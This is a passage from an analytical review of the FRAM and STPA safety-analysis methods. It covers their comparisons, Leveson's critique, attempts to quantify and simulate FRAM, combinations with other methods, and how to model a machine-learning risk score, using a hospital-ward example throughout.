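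*Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* (Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, had a better design. It applied both methods to a published mathematical model of people who share a natural resource, such as water, and depend on infrastructure, such as canals, to use it. One author used FRAM and another used STPA, and they compared their analyses only after both had finished.

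The FRAM analyst had to turn the equations into a sequence of activities and chose resource extraction as the main process. For each function, the analyst asked what would happen if there were more or less of it. Stronger political will, for instance, would speed up extraction by helping to overcome administrative difficulties. The STPA analyst found three control loops in the equations, including one in which users pay fees to the organisations that maintain the infrastructure. If those organisations spent too little, the infrastructure could decay past a critical point. Users would then produce less, which would discourage both sides from investing. Users might also leave the system if they could earn more elsewhere.

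Both analysts saw that overuse could exhaust the resource. Political will appeared only in the FRAM results, while the departure of users and the spiral of decay appeared only in the STPA results. Demmer and colleagues judged that the methods led to similar conclusions about the key issues and that neither was preferable.

The design can't support much more than that. With one analyst per method, any difference in the results might come from the analyst rather than the method. The FRAM analyst also stopped after describing the functions and the effects of changing them, without looking for functional resonance, the part of FRAM that might have found something new. Because the system existed only as a set of equations, there was nobody to interview and no gap between procedure and practice to discover.

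Demmer and colleagues were mainly interested in delays, and I think they make a mistaken claim about how STPA handles them. They write that the step of identifying unsafe control actions does not explicitly consider missing or delayed actions, and that an expert should consider them anyway. But "not provided" and "too early or too late" are two of the four standard categories of unsafe control action. They also note that the STPA handbook mentions delays in many of its scenarios. Their own list of unsafe actions was mostly about amounts, such as fees that were too low, and they added afterwards that a slow adjustment could do the same damage. They found that FRAM requires users to decide in advance what happens when something comes late. This forces users to think about timing, but it also makes the model depend more on who builds it.

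Demmer and colleagues summarise three other comparisons, which analysed accidents. Qiao, Li and Liu (2019) studied incidents in coal mines and judged the analysis based on Leveson's approach more comprehensive than FRAM, but harder to understand because its diagrams were poorer. Yousefi and colleagues (2019) studied a refinery accident and considered the main difference to be the hierarchy of control that Leveson's approach defines, whereas FRAM gave a broader view of the effects that followed. De Linhares and colleagues (2021) studied a submarine that flooded after a mechanical failure, and called the methods complementary but very different in detail and scope.

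These judgements are plausible, and they fit the ward case. But all three teams already knew the outcome, so they could judge only how fully each method explained an accident. They could not tell whether either would have helped anyone find the danger beforehand. An analysis described as "more comprehensive" may also just be longer. McCormack and colleagues did check several methods against a benchmark analysis, though for a hypothetical manual task.

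Demmer and colleagues suggest using STPA first, to deal with foreseeable hazards, and then FRAM, to see how the system copes with the rest. Others have merged the methods more closely, as Toda and colleagues did in 2018 for a railway crossing.

### Leveson's objections and the replies

Leveson objects to all of Safety-II, and she considers FRAM part of it. One of her complaints is that "goes right" is too vague to guide anyone. She notes that a chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which counts as something going right, while releasing toxic chemicals. Because successes and harm can increase together, maximising what goes right does not guarantee safety. STPA avoids this problem by making the analyst name the losses first.

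Leveson also thinks people learn little from success. Rasmussen had argued that workers under pressure to be efficient drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour, and she adds that they usually find the boundary only by crossing it. Operators used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The nurse who omitted the drug had likewise seen the omission go well every time. This is a strong argument against treating a good outcome as proof of a good practice. It is weaker against FRAM, because a FRAM analyst studies how people do the work as well as how it turns out. An analyst who watched a few ordinary nights on the ward would see readings waiting on paper, and could work out what would happen if the phone were slow, before any patient came to harm.

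Leveson says that FRAM produces a specification, or description of a system, and that she could find no method for analysing that description. She compares FRAM to SADT, a diagramming technique from the 1960s that also describes a process as functions with inputs, outputs, controls and resources, and that engineers have used only for fairly simple processes. She doubts that anyone could describe an aircraft or a nuclear plant this way. She also says that she has no experience with FRAM and cannot evaluate it, and that she relied on Hollnagel's two books on Safety-II. Those books are a poor guide to the method. FRAM does include an analysis, in which the analyst traces variability through the couplings, but it depends on judgement and has no mathematics behind it. The lack of mathematics is the part of her criticism that holds up best.

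Leveson also argues that functional resonance is still linear causation, despite Hollnagel's claims. Whether it is depends largely on which of her definitions of "linear" is used. She sometimes calls a chain linear if each event is necessary and sufficient for the next. The ward's bad night is not linear in that sense, because no single delay was sufficient. Elsewhere she also counts "A and B together lead to C" as linear, and treats only feedback, where effects influence their causes, as nonlinear. The ward model is linear by that definition because it has no feedback loops.

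A car's brakes are Leveson's best counterexample to Hollnagel's principle that successes and failures are equivalent. Brakes stop the car because they perform as designed, and they fail to stop it because their performance varies from the design. The principle seems to be about people and organisations, and Hollnagel assumes that technical functions hardly vary. A FRAM analyst therefore starts with little variability to study in a system that is mostly hardware.

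The deeper disagreement is over how much to rely on people. At Fukushima, operators needed electrical power to shut the reactors down safely, but the supply was in a basement that the tsunami flooded. Leveson says the operators may have been as resilient as anyone could wish, but the design left them nothing to do. The Surfing Complexity blog post *safe by design* (2020) gives the resilience engineers' answer that no design is ever complete, so operators must adapt to fill the gaps. Their adaptations usually help, but investigators tend to notice them only when they don't. The blogger agrees with both sides.

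Several others also avoid choosing. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argued before Leveson's paper that hospitals should not dismiss Safety-I merely because they had often applied it badly. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, observes that writers on all three approaches say little about risk. PSNet, a US patient-safety website, summarises his view as a case for joining risk science to safety science. The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel* welcomed Leveson's history of the field and warned Hollnagel's supporters that they might find parts of it challenging. Cooper (2020), however, shares Leveson's hostility. *The Emperor has no clothes* criticises Safety-II along with its relatives, which he regards as resilience engineering under other names.

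The two sides disagree less on practical questions than their tone suggests. Leveson says nobody would argue against letting operators vary their performance if the design makes it safe. She says this requires that operators can notice a hazard in time, get accurate information about the system, and take some action that will help. The ward nurse who notices a confused patient can take such an action only if the response team will come without a score.

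## Can FRAM models be quantified and simulated?

Some FRAM users share Leveson's complaint that the method has no mathematical basis. They have scored variability, simulated how it spreads, ranked functions by their place in the network and translated FRAM diagrams into formal languages. These extensions help analysts compare situations and search large models. There is little evidence that they predict outcomes, because most of the numbers are experts' estimates and the studies seldom compare their results with later events.

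The demand for numbers comes mainly from engineers. Slater and Hill (2025), in *An "Intelligent" FMV (FRAM Model Visualiser)*, write that engineers do not take FRAM seriously because it gives no failure frequencies, while human-factors specialists see no need for them. A full probabilistic risk analysis would supply those frequencies, but it is now too expensive for routine work, so engineers use cheaper methods that they do not quite trust. Model size is another reason to simulate, since few people could trace every combination of variations by hand through a model as large as the one McNab and colleagues made of sepsis care.

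### Scores and random draws

Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, kept Hollnagel's description of an output by its timing and precision and converted his terms into scores from 1 to 4. The last two columns of the table give the probabilities their experts assigned to each score for an output that is usually late and usually precise. The nurses' entry of vital signs on the ward fits that description.

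| Score | Timing | Precision | Chance, if usually late | Chance, if usually precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Precise | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Too early | Acceptable | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Too late | Imprecise | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Not at all | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The variability of an output is the product of its timing score Vᵀ and its precision score Vᴾ:

OV = Vᵀ × Vᴾ

Late but precise readings therefore score 3 × 1 = 3. The experts then judge how each coupling affects this variability, with one factor for timing (aᵀ) and one for precision (aᴾ). A factor of 2 means the coupling amplifies variability, 1 means it has no effect, and 0.5 means it damps it. The response team on the ward refuses readings more than an hour old, so an analyst might set aᵀ at 2 and aᴾ at 1 for that coupling.

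The last factor, e, represents the situation. The analyst lists m conditions, such as workload or equipment faults, and rates how much each one increases variability in a given scenario (SPC is 4 for high, 2 for low and 1 for none). The analyst also rates each condition's impact on the function (b is 1 for high, 0.5 for moderate and 0 for none). The factor e is the average of SPC × b over the m conditions, or 1 if that average is below 1.

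e = max(1, (SPC₁b₁ + … + SPCₘbₘ) / m)

VPN = Vᵀ × Vᴾ × aᵀ × aᴾ × e

VPN is the final index for the coupling. Suppose the analyst considers two conditions on the ward, workload and computer faults, with impacts of 1 and 0.5 on data entry. On a busy night without computer faults, e is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 2 = 2.25. On a quiet night the average is 0.75, so e is raised to 1. Late but precise readings score 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 2.25 = 13.5 on the busy night and 6 on the quiet one.

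But the nurses are not always late, so Patriarca and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random draws. In each of 1,000 rounds, their program draws timing and precision scores using the experts' probabilities, then calculates VPN. They treat a coupling as critical if more than 5% of the results exceed 24, which is the VPN of an output that is late (3) and only acceptable in precision (2), on a coupling that amplifies variability (2), in a scenario that doubles it (2).

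On the busy night, any late reading that is less than precise exceeds the threshold of 24, since 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 2.25 = 27. The combinations above the threshold have a total probability of 24.5%, so the coupling is critical. On the quiet night, the only combination above the threshold is readings that are both wrong and too late to be useful, which has a probability of 0.5%.

With only sixteen combinations of scores per coupling, an analyst could do this without random draws. A more serious limit is that the formula rates each coupling separately, so in the calculation a late entry does not delay the nurse's assessment in the next step. Patriarca and colleagues look for resonance afterwards, by searching for chains of at least two critical couplings. This method could still miss the ward's bad night, because it consisted of three delays that were each harmless alone.

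The result also depends on the scale. *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, which compares a human driver with an automated car, scores lateness as 4 and acceptable precision as 3, so an output that is late but acceptably precise gets 12. The same output gets 6 from Patriarca and colleagues. The overtaking study improves on their method in one respect, because whether a coupling amplifies or damps variability depends on the actual output. An on-time output damps variability and a late one amplifies it.

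Patriarca and colleagues applied their method to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. Their model had 24 functions, and three experts supplied the numbers. The six scenarios differed in the controller's condition and in whether a disruption such as a blackout occurred. For the coupling between pilot-controller communication and an aircraft starting to cross, no draws exceeded 24 in the calmest scenario, 27.5% did in the next four, and 77% did in the worst. The researchers recommended monitoring whether people use standard phrases and full call signs. They did not compare their ranking with actual incursions, but suggested that real data might help to validate the method.

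Some of the paper's printed results cannot follow from its printed scores. For example, the coupling for the notices to pilots that help keep the airport surface clear has factors of 1 and 0.5, and e is at most 1.75, so the highest possible result is 4 × 4 × 1 × 0.5 × 1.75 = 14. Yet the paper reports that 0.4% of the draws exceeded 24 in two scenarios. That is too few to make the coupling critical, but readers cannot reproduce the calculation from the paper alone.

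Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues also used the approach on railways in *FRAM to assess performance variability in everyday work* (2017), where they again relied at least partly on expert judgement for the distributions.

### Simulating how working conditions spread

Hirose's doctoral thesis, *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Kyoto University, 2020), simulates FRAM models in which a change in one function can alter the next. Each function has its own set of eleven working conditions, such as available time, training and quality of communication. Each condition is scored from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The analyst starts a run by changing some of the scores, and the program calculates the effects.

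First, the conditions within a function adjust to each other. Available time, for instance, depends on how many goals people are pursuing at once. The program moves each dependent score towards the scores it depends on:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the dependent score, xⱼ is the score of a condition that affects it, and wⱼ is the weight of that condition. If available time has a score of 80 and the only condition affecting it has a score of 30 and a weight of 0.1, the score for available time falls to 75.

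Next, the program converts the scores into a probability that the action fails. Hirose took this step from CREAM, Hollnagel's 1998 method for estimating human reliability, which gives each of the four control modes a range of failure probabilities. The ranges are 0.000005 to 0.01 for strategic control, 0.001 to 0.1 for tactical, 0.01 to 0.5 for opportunistic and 0.1 to 1 for scrambled. Because the ranges overlap, Hirose uses fuzzy logic, which lets a situation belong partly to several modes, and calculates one probability from the mixture.

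Finally, the change spreads to the functions downstream. Hirose multiplies some of their scores by the ratio of the old failure probability to the new one:

new x = old x × (old p / new p)

If the probability that data entry fails rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the available-time score for the nurse's assessment might fall from 80 to 40. This raises the assessment's failure probability, and the program repeats the steps until no downstream function remains. Oddly, the same rule would cut the score from 80 to 8 if the probability rose from 0.001 to 0.01, although data entry would still succeed 99 times in 100.

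This first version produces snapshots. Hirose then added ideas from cellular automata, grids whose cells repeatedly update based on the state of their neighbours, so that analysts can follow the safety of each function over time. He applied his models to an air crash, a rule of thumb in steelmaking, and drivers taking over from an automated car. In the driving case, the results suggested that drivers must stay involved.

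The numbers have a weak basis. Hirose says that statistics or experts should determine how scores translate into ratings such as "efficient", but he used simple triangular curves for convenience. Analysts also choose the weights. Hirose notes that Hollnagel now considers CREAM obsolete, but Hirose still finds it useful for representing the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. The crash and the steelmaking rule were known beforehand, so the simulations could help explain them but could not test whether the method can predict events.

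### Ranking functions in a network

A FRAM model is also a network, so analysts can use measures from network theory to find the functions that deserve attention first. The overtaking study uses these, among others:

- Katz centrality measures how much a function influences the rest of the system, including indirectly. Longer routes count for less.
- Closeness centrality measures how few steps separate a function from all the others, with separate values for incoming and outgoing routes.
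- Betweenness centrality measures how often a function lies on the shortest route between two others.
- Clustered variability adds up the variability directly upstream and downstream of a function, to show where highly variable functions sit next to each other.

On the ward, recording vital signs and calling the response team each have a betweenness of 6, the nurse's assessment has 5, and the software's risk score has 0. When two routes are equally short, each counts half. The call scores high because every route to treatment passes through it. The software scores 0 because the functions it connects are also coupled directly. Yet on most nights its alert starts the assessment. Betweenness weights a coupling that starts a function the same as one that only informs it, so an analyst who relied on this ranking would overlook the software.

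Clustered variability avoids part of this problem, but it needs numbers for the variability. The overtaking study has a better basis for these numbers than most. It drew on a driving simulator, interviews and a survey for the human driver, and it included a step to validate the model. Even if the model describes overtaking well, the highest-ranked functions may not be the ones behind most crashes. Only crash or near-crash records could show whether they are.

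Large models remain hard to analyse. Patriarca and Simone (2024), in *Conceptualization of a functional random walker for the analysis of socio-technical systems*, propose a random walk through the network that accounts for the variability passing between functions. Slater, in *Introducing Hierarchical Grouping in the FRAM Model Visualizer Sandbox*, describes a simpler aid. Analysts can fold several functions, such as the separate actions of removing a tyre in a Formula 1 pit stop, into one and open the group only when they need the detail.

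### Replaying work and calculating probabilities

DynaFRAM, a program from Memorial University of Newfoundland, adds time to a FRAM model. The analyst supplies a record of when each function was active and what it produced, and the program replays that record on the diagram. On the ward, an analyst could replay the ordinary night and the bad night to see where they differ. The data can come from observation or a simulator, which makes them better grounded than expert scores. But a replay doesn't predict what will happen, so its value depends on how many nights someone has recorded.

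The FMV software can now also calculate with data that users attach to functions. Hill and Slater (2024) explain in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that the developers added a layer for this data because users wanted it. Each item has a name and a value, and a function can change the value when it runs. An analyst could attach the time of measurement to the ward's readings and a delay to each function, and the software could work out how old the readings are when the team asks for them. An early version of FMV also linked timing and precision, which Patriarca and colleagues score separately. A function that already varied and had to be on time became less precise.

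Slater and Hill's 2025 version uses the same layer for probabilities. They compare a FRAM function to the artificial neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943, which adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The probability that a function delivers its output is the probability that the aspects it needs are present, times the probability that the function itself works, given what has happened upstream. They also limit how uncertain an aspect may be. In a simplified model of four safety barriers, they required each aspect to be at least 90% likely, and the sequence stopped at the second barrier according to their text and at the third according to a caption. This shows that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't test those rules against a real plant.

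Multiplying probabilities can give the wrong result when functions share a source. Suppose the ward's readings are in the computer on time on 90% of occasions, and the nurse's assessment uses both the readings and the alert that the software generates from them. If the software never fails, she has both on time on 90% of occasions, because a late entry delays both. Multiplying 90% by 90% would wrongly give 81%.

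An earlier approach from Slater's consultancy, Cambrensis, represented a FRAM model as a Bayesian network, which calculates how the probability of one event depends on others. Bellini (2017), in *Quantify resilience enhancement of UTS through exploiting connect community*, objected that this approach passes all the variability of an upstream output on to the next function. It cannot represent a function that absorbs some of that variability, as the nurse does when she measures a patient again.

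### Formal specifications and model checking

Other researchers use FRAM to get an exact description of a system without putting numbers on variability. Oda and colleagues, in Macedo and Pierce's *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022), point out that a formal specification defines precisely what software must do, but many future users cannot read it or see how it fits their work. They therefore draw the current work as a FRAM model, draw it again with the planned software, then write the software's functions in VDM-SL, a formal specification language. Labels in the text link each operation to its function in the diagram.

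Their example is a system in which reviewers bid for the academic papers they want to review. While writing the formal specification, they found that reviewers would need to view their bids and that the chair would need to view proposed assignments, so they added both to the FRAM diagram. Writing the specification exposed gaps in the model that the red rings in FMV cannot show. The system was a small experimental development, though, and the benefit may be harder to obtain in a hospital.

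Model checking is closer to FRAM's aim. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and reports any that break a given rule. Hirose writes that Duan and colleagues combined model checking with FRAM in 2015 to search for paths that could lead to hazards, and that Yang and colleagues extended the work in 2017 using the SPIN model checker.

The ward example shows why this suits functional resonance. Each of the bad night's three delays can happen or not, which gives eight combinations. Only the combination of all three breaks the response team's one-hour rule, and a checker would find it without anyone suspecting it. Scoring couplings one at a time could miss it. However, the checker cannot determine how often the combination occurs, and it considers only the delays that the analyst has put into the model.

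Iino and colleagues start from measurements. They combined FRAM with a formal requirements language and a machine-learning model of normal behaviour to detect and explain anomalies in the thermal control system of the International Space Station's Japanese module. Their summary, which Slater has posted, does not include a detection rate.

### A return to failure probabilities?

FRAM was meant to replace estimates of how often people fail. However, Hirose's simulation calculates the probability that an action fails, and Slater and Hill calculate the probability that a barrier fails when someone needs it. Slater says this work is reminiscent of that of the specialists who once had to supply human-error data for engineers' risk calculations.

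The objection matters in practice. On the ward's good night, the nurse broke off her round, which would have raised the timing score and might have made the coupling critical. Like STPA's table of unsafe commands, the formula leaves out the help that the confused patient received.

Supporters of quantification have several answers. Patriarca and colleagues score how far an output departs from what the next function needs, whoever or whatever caused it, and they use a factor of 0.5 to allow for damping. Slater gives each function a limit on how much variation it tolerates before it stops or turns to a backup, and argues that people can adapt in ways machines usually cannot. He also cites Sujan and colleagues' view that analysts may use FRAM either to build a computational model or to write a reflective account of the work, so the numbers need not replace the narrative. Slater and Hill suggest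 that the numbers would be useful even if they were only relative ratings.

The last answer is the most convincing because it depends least on the scores being accurate. Comparing a busy night with a quiet one requires only that the scores err in roughly the same way for both. An absolute probability requires much more, including knowing how the variations are related. Suppose each of the ward's three delays happens on one night in ten. If the delays are independent, all three coincide about one night in a thousand. If they all happen on the same busy nights, they coincide one night in ten. Asking three experts to estimate each function separately would not show which is the case. The hospital would have to record the delays together, on ordinary nights as well as bad ones.

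## How is FRAM combined with STPA and other methods?

A hospital that records its delays must still work out which combinations of them are dangerous, and FRAM gives analysts no checklist for doing so. FRAM diagrams also become hard to read for large systems, and they don't include failure data. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by borrowing from established methods, including STPA, and they nearly always report an improvement. Their studies can seldom show whether the improvement came from combining the methods or from analyzing the same system twice.

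### STPA's questions in a FRAM model

A FRAM analyst may find out which functions vary and still not know how to make the system safe. To address this problem, Toda, Matsubara and Takada (2018), in *FRAM/STPA*, applied STPA's questions to a FRAM model. They had noticed that two of STPA's categories, "not provided" and "too early or too late", closely match the way FRAM describes the timing of an output.

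The analyst first models what the system has to do, without deciding which sensors or computers will do it. Toda and colleagues recommend this because a model that includes the equipment gets large, takes longer to analyse and makes hazards easier to overlook. The analyst then asks STPA's four questions about every aspect of every function, skipping any that make no sense for a given aspect. In STPA alone, the analyst asks them only about commands, but here they also cover resources, preconditions and time limits.

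For each answer, the analyst records the deviation, its effects on the function and on the whole system, and a severity of 9 (dangerous), 5 (undesirable) or 1 (mildest). On the ward, one row might cover the vital signs as a precondition for calling the response team. If the readings are too old, the nurse has to take them again and a patient who is getting worse waits longer, which would rate a 9.

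STPA's questions are mostly about timing, but a FRAM output can also be imprecise. Toda and colleagues later added "too much" and "too little" for outputs.

### A railway crossing and a lane change

The first test was a railway crossing. When a sensor detects an approaching train, the gate comes down and the alarm sounds, and when another sensor detects that the train has passed, the gate rises and the alarm stops. If a second train approaches in the meantime, the system masks a sensor so that the sequence does not start twice. Toda and colleagues compared their table with an STPA analysis of the same crossing from an introductory Japanese textbook. In slides on the work, Toda and colleagues give these counts:

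| | FRAM/STPA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 87 | 16 |
| Severity 9 | 48 | 9 |
| Severity 5 | 27 | 3 |
| Severity 1 | 12 | 4 |

Of the 87 entries, 53 were classed as new and 34 as similar to something in the STPA results. The combined method missed two of the hazards that STPA found.

The gap between 87 and 16 is mostly due to how many questions the analysts asked. The STPA model had four commands (start ringing, stop ringing, mask and unmask), and asking four questions about each gives 16 entries. The share of entries rated 9 is almost the same for both methods, at 55% and 56%. Toda and colleagues also acknowledge that the same hazard can appear under several aspects. For example, an alarm that sounds only after the train has arrived counts as three new entries, because its input may be late, its output may be late or its time limit may be too long. The 34 similar entries correspond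 to 14 STPA hazards. If the 53 new entries repeat at the same rate, they represent about 22 separate hazards, which would still be a useful gain.

It is less clear whether STPA would have missed them. Toda and colleagues say the late alarm is new because it results from slow processing inside the equipment, while STPA examines only commands and feedback. But their account of STPA covers the four questions and not the last step, in which the analyst asks what could cause each unsafe command. At that step, slow processing would be an obvious explanation for a late alarm.

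The FRAM analysis missed two hazards: the system might mask the wrong sensor, so that the crossing does not respond to a train, or unmask the wrong one. The model had a function for masking but did not represent the individual sensors, because it described functions and not equipment. The analyst therefore had no reason to ask which sensor the system had masked.

The second case was a car changing lanes. Toda and colleagues modelled it with six functions, from checking the car's position to readjusting its speed and angle, and this time included the two added questions. If the car overestimates the gap in the next lane, it makes a dangerous move (severity 9). If it underestimates the gap, it stays where it is (severity 5). Steering too sharply and steering too gently were both rated 9. These hazards are plausible, but without an STPA analysis of the lane change for comparison, the case cannot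 show that STPA would miss them. An STPA analyst could list an overly sharp steering command as unsafe when given.

In both cases the analysts considered one deviation at a time. Toda and colleagues leave the effects of small variations, and of several variations together, to future work. The combined method could therefore miss the ward's bad night, and an analyst looking for functional resonance still has to trace the couplings afterwards.

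### What researchers combine, and why

*A Review of the Application of FRAM and STAMP Approaches* (Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau, 2022) covers 59 papers published since 2004 that combined FRAM or STAMP with another method. Of these, 33 were on FRAM and 26 were on STAMP, mostly on STPA. Researchers said they combined methods mainly because FRAM or STAMP alone had left a gap between expected and actual results, and because some analyses needed numbers.

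The need for numbers seems to have mattered more for FRAM. Going by the review's summaries, about three-quarters of the FRAM papers added a way to calculate with the model or check it by computer, such as fuzzy logic, Bayesian networks or model checking. Only a few added another way of finding hazards. Jensen and Aven (2017), for example, studied a lifting operation by combining FRAM with Anticipatory Failure Determination, in which analysts try to invent ways to make the system fail. Six STAMP papers extended that method to security, so that analysts could consider deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

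Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau found only one paper that combined FRAM with STAMP, by Toda and colleagues. They also cite a possible second, a submarine study by de Linhares and colleagues that used STAMP, FRAM and a resilience questionnaire in successive phases. The count probably depends on whether using the methods in turn is considered combining them.

The reviewers conclude that the combined approaches are more effective than either method alone. The evidence for this is weak, because they selected papers by title and abstract and summarised what each paper claimed without assessing how well it had tested the claim. Researchers who invent a combination also have little reason to publish it if it adds nothing. The reviewers do note some drawbacks. Li and colleagues (2019) found more contributing factors when they joined FRAM to a classification of accident causes, but the combined method was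 more complicated to use than either method alone. Huang and colleagues (2022) needed historical frequencies for every risk factor.

New combinations keep appearing. *Proceedings of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers* published *A fusion of FMEA and FRAM* (2026) in July.

### Levels, tasks and barriers

*Defining the functional resonance analysis space* (Patriarca, Bergström and Di Gravio, 2017) adds an abstraction hierarchy to FRAM to keep large models manageable. The hierarchy describes the same system at several levels, from its general purpose down to particular actions. The paper also separates functions by agent, meaning whoever or whatever carries them out. On the ward, the top level might have the single function "to detect patients who are getting worse". The four familiar functions would be on the next level, and fitting the blood-pressure cuff and typing in the figures would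 be below those. An analyst could then follow the nurse's work from one level to the next, or compare the nurse with the software at the same level.

In slides for a meeting of FRAM users, Patriarca (2017) links this to Hollnagel's advice to cover the whole activity first. The hierarchy makes a model easier to navigate, but the analyst must still decide which details matter. Patriarca and colleagues applied it to railways and describe the results as conceptual.

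Human reliability analysis supplies the failure data, which are estimates of how likely a person is to get a particular task wrong. Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau cite a 2017 study in which De Felice and colleagues combined this analysis with FRAM at a petrochemical company. De Felice's team calculated error probabilities for the human functions and used the couplings to estimate the effect on downstream functions.

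Mohsendokht, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic risk analysis of complex socio-technical systems from the safety-II perspective*, combine FRAM with hierarchical task analysis and a Bayesian network to study seaport operations. They first use hierarchical task analysis, which divides a job into tasks and subtasks, to identify the FRAM functions. They then build a Bayesian network for the variability within each function and link it to the FRAM model. They argue that some earlier attempts to quantify FRAM modelled the couplings but treated the functions as almost constant, while others modelled variation within functions but simplified the couplings. A task analysis gives the analyst an orderly list of functions, but if the list comes from manuals, the model will initially describe work-as-imagined.

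Researchers have also combined FRAM with bow-tie diagrams, which engineers draw around one unwanted event, such as a fuel tank overflowing. Threats that could cause the event are on the left, its consequences are on the right, and barriers are on the paths between. Industry guidance requires each barrier to be independent of the others on its path. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024), a preprint, redraws the barriers as FRAM functions, so the diagram also shows what each one depends on. For example, an alarm may need regular maintenance and an alert operator.

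Its main example is the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in December 2005 and the vapour caught fire. In the FRAM version, an operator monitors the fuel level using a series of alarms. If the operator ignores the lower alarms and the last one fails, nobody detects the overflow in time. The preprint suggests wiring the last alarm to stop the pumps. A similar redrawing of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig accident shows how much the driller relied on other teams for cement, drilling mud and data.

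These redrawn diagrams clearly show how the barriers depend on each other, but investigators had already studied both accidents at length, and the industry guidance had already identified one of the gaps at Buncefield, the lack of a leak detector.

### Joining fault trees, STPA and FRAM

Slater (2025), in *The Full Set*, proposes combining several of these methods in one framework. Fault trees, which trace a system failure back to combinations of component failures, would supply the expected reliability of equipment, and human reliability analysis would supply that of people's tasks. STAMP would describe who supervises whom, and FRAM would show how variations spread. Slater also cites researchers who use language models to draft STPA and FRAM analyses, but he thinks experts must check the drafts because the models still lack real systems reasoning.

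The proposal has no worked example, and the methods do not fit together easily. In a fault tree, a component has either failed or not. Nothing failed on the ward's bad night, so an analyst would have to define events such as "readings entered twenty minutes late" before a fault tree could include them. The tree could then correctly represent the night as an outcome that requires all three delays. But somebody must first suspect that the delays could combine, and FRAM would have to help with that step.

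In *Understanding the challenger disaster*, Slater and Pomeroy tried a more modest pairing on the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. They used STPA to identify unsafe decisions and poor feedback between NASA and its contractors, and FRAM to trace variation in how each level of the organisation worked. From the two analyses, they explained the loss as the combined effect of budget pressure, familiar risks and weakened engineering warnings. This is a fuller explanation than a slogan such as "normalisation of deviance", though it was again made in hindsight.

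### Combination or second look?

An analyst who examines a system a second time will usually find something new, whichever method she uses. To separate this effect from the benefit of combining methods, researchers could give some teams a second round of STPA and others a round of FRAM, with equal time, and score both against the same independent list of hazards. Toda and colleagues did not run such a comparison. They also took their description of the crossing from the same textbook as the STPA model, so they may have known that model's results when they filled in their own table.

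Some of their findings probably come from combining the methods. The questions about resources and preconditions arose because a FRAM model includes both, and the wrong-sensor hazards dropped out of the analysis because the model had nowhere to record them. The lane-change results depend less on FRAM, because HAZOP teams already ask whether a flow is too great or too small, and an analyst could ask the same about an STPA command without drawing a FRAM model.

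Running the methods one after the other raises a similar problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies both methods to an AI coding agent and aligns its FRAM functions with the STPA control structure. This makes the results easier to compare, but the second analysis inherits the boundaries of the first. Researchers who compare methods often recommend both. According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, Bensaci and colleagues found STPA superior to bow-tie analysis for mobile robots but still recommended using the two.

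The extra work can be considerable. Asking STPA's four questions about each of the ward's four commands gives sixteen questions. The ward's FRAM model has sixteen entries under its four main functions, and Toda and colleagues' procedure would require about seventy questions. "Vital signs recorded" alone appears four times. The repetition is somewhat useful because late readings do different harm in different places, but someone has to work through all of it. Toda and colleagues say that even the crossing took time and that a more detailed model would take longer, but they don't give hours.

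They would therefore use the combined method early, before engineers have chosen the equipment, and then use a method such as STPA for the hazards that the equipment adds. They expect this to reduce the work of the later analysis. The reduction applies mainly to new systems. The ward already has its software and telephones, so the hospital would have to do most of the work of both analyses.

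## How can a machine-learning component be modelled as a FRAM function?

Suppose the hospital replaces the formula behind the ward's risk score with a machine-learning model. The formula added up points for each abnormal reading. The model learns its rules from the records of thousands of past patients, some of whom got worse. The FRAM diagram can stay the same, but the alert will vary in a different way, and FRAM's usual assumption about technology is little help here.

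Hollnagel's default assumption that machines hardly vary holds only under nominal conditions, the ones their designers planned for. The maker of a thermometer can list these conditions. Nobody can do this for the ward's model, because its nominal conditions depend on which patients its training data included. The model will also misjudge some patients who are just like the ones it learned from.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that its FRAM analysis of an AI coding agent had to override the default, and suggests that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither traditionally technological nor human. An extension may not be necessary, because Hollnagel already lets analysts drop the default and sorts functions into human, technological and organisational mainly for convenience. A single new default for AI would also often be a poor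 guess. A coding agent may write different code each time it gets the same task, while the ward's model gives the same readings the same score every time. It is more useful to describe how a particular model's output varies, using test results where they exist.

### The six aspects of a learned model

For the ward's model, the aspects might look like this. The last column names the function that supplies each one.

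| Aspect | Ward's model | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Vital signs recorded | To record vital signs |
| Output | Risk alert | Goes to the nurse's assessment |
| Precondition | Patient resembles those in the training data | No function yet |
| Resource | Computing power | To run the hospital's computers |
| Control | Alert threshold; model version | To set the alert threshold; to update the model |
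| Time | Score due within a minute of data entry | To set the alert threshold |

The precondition is the most unusual entry because a learned model runs even when it is not met. According to the preprint *Complex Systems Modelling* (2024), a function in Hollnagel's model interpreter waits if an aspect is missing. But if a learned model's training data contained no pregnant women, whose normal pulse is faster, it will still score a pregnant patient without signalling that the case is unusual. The analyst should therefore record the precondition as something that ought to be true, and treat its absence as a source of imprecise output.

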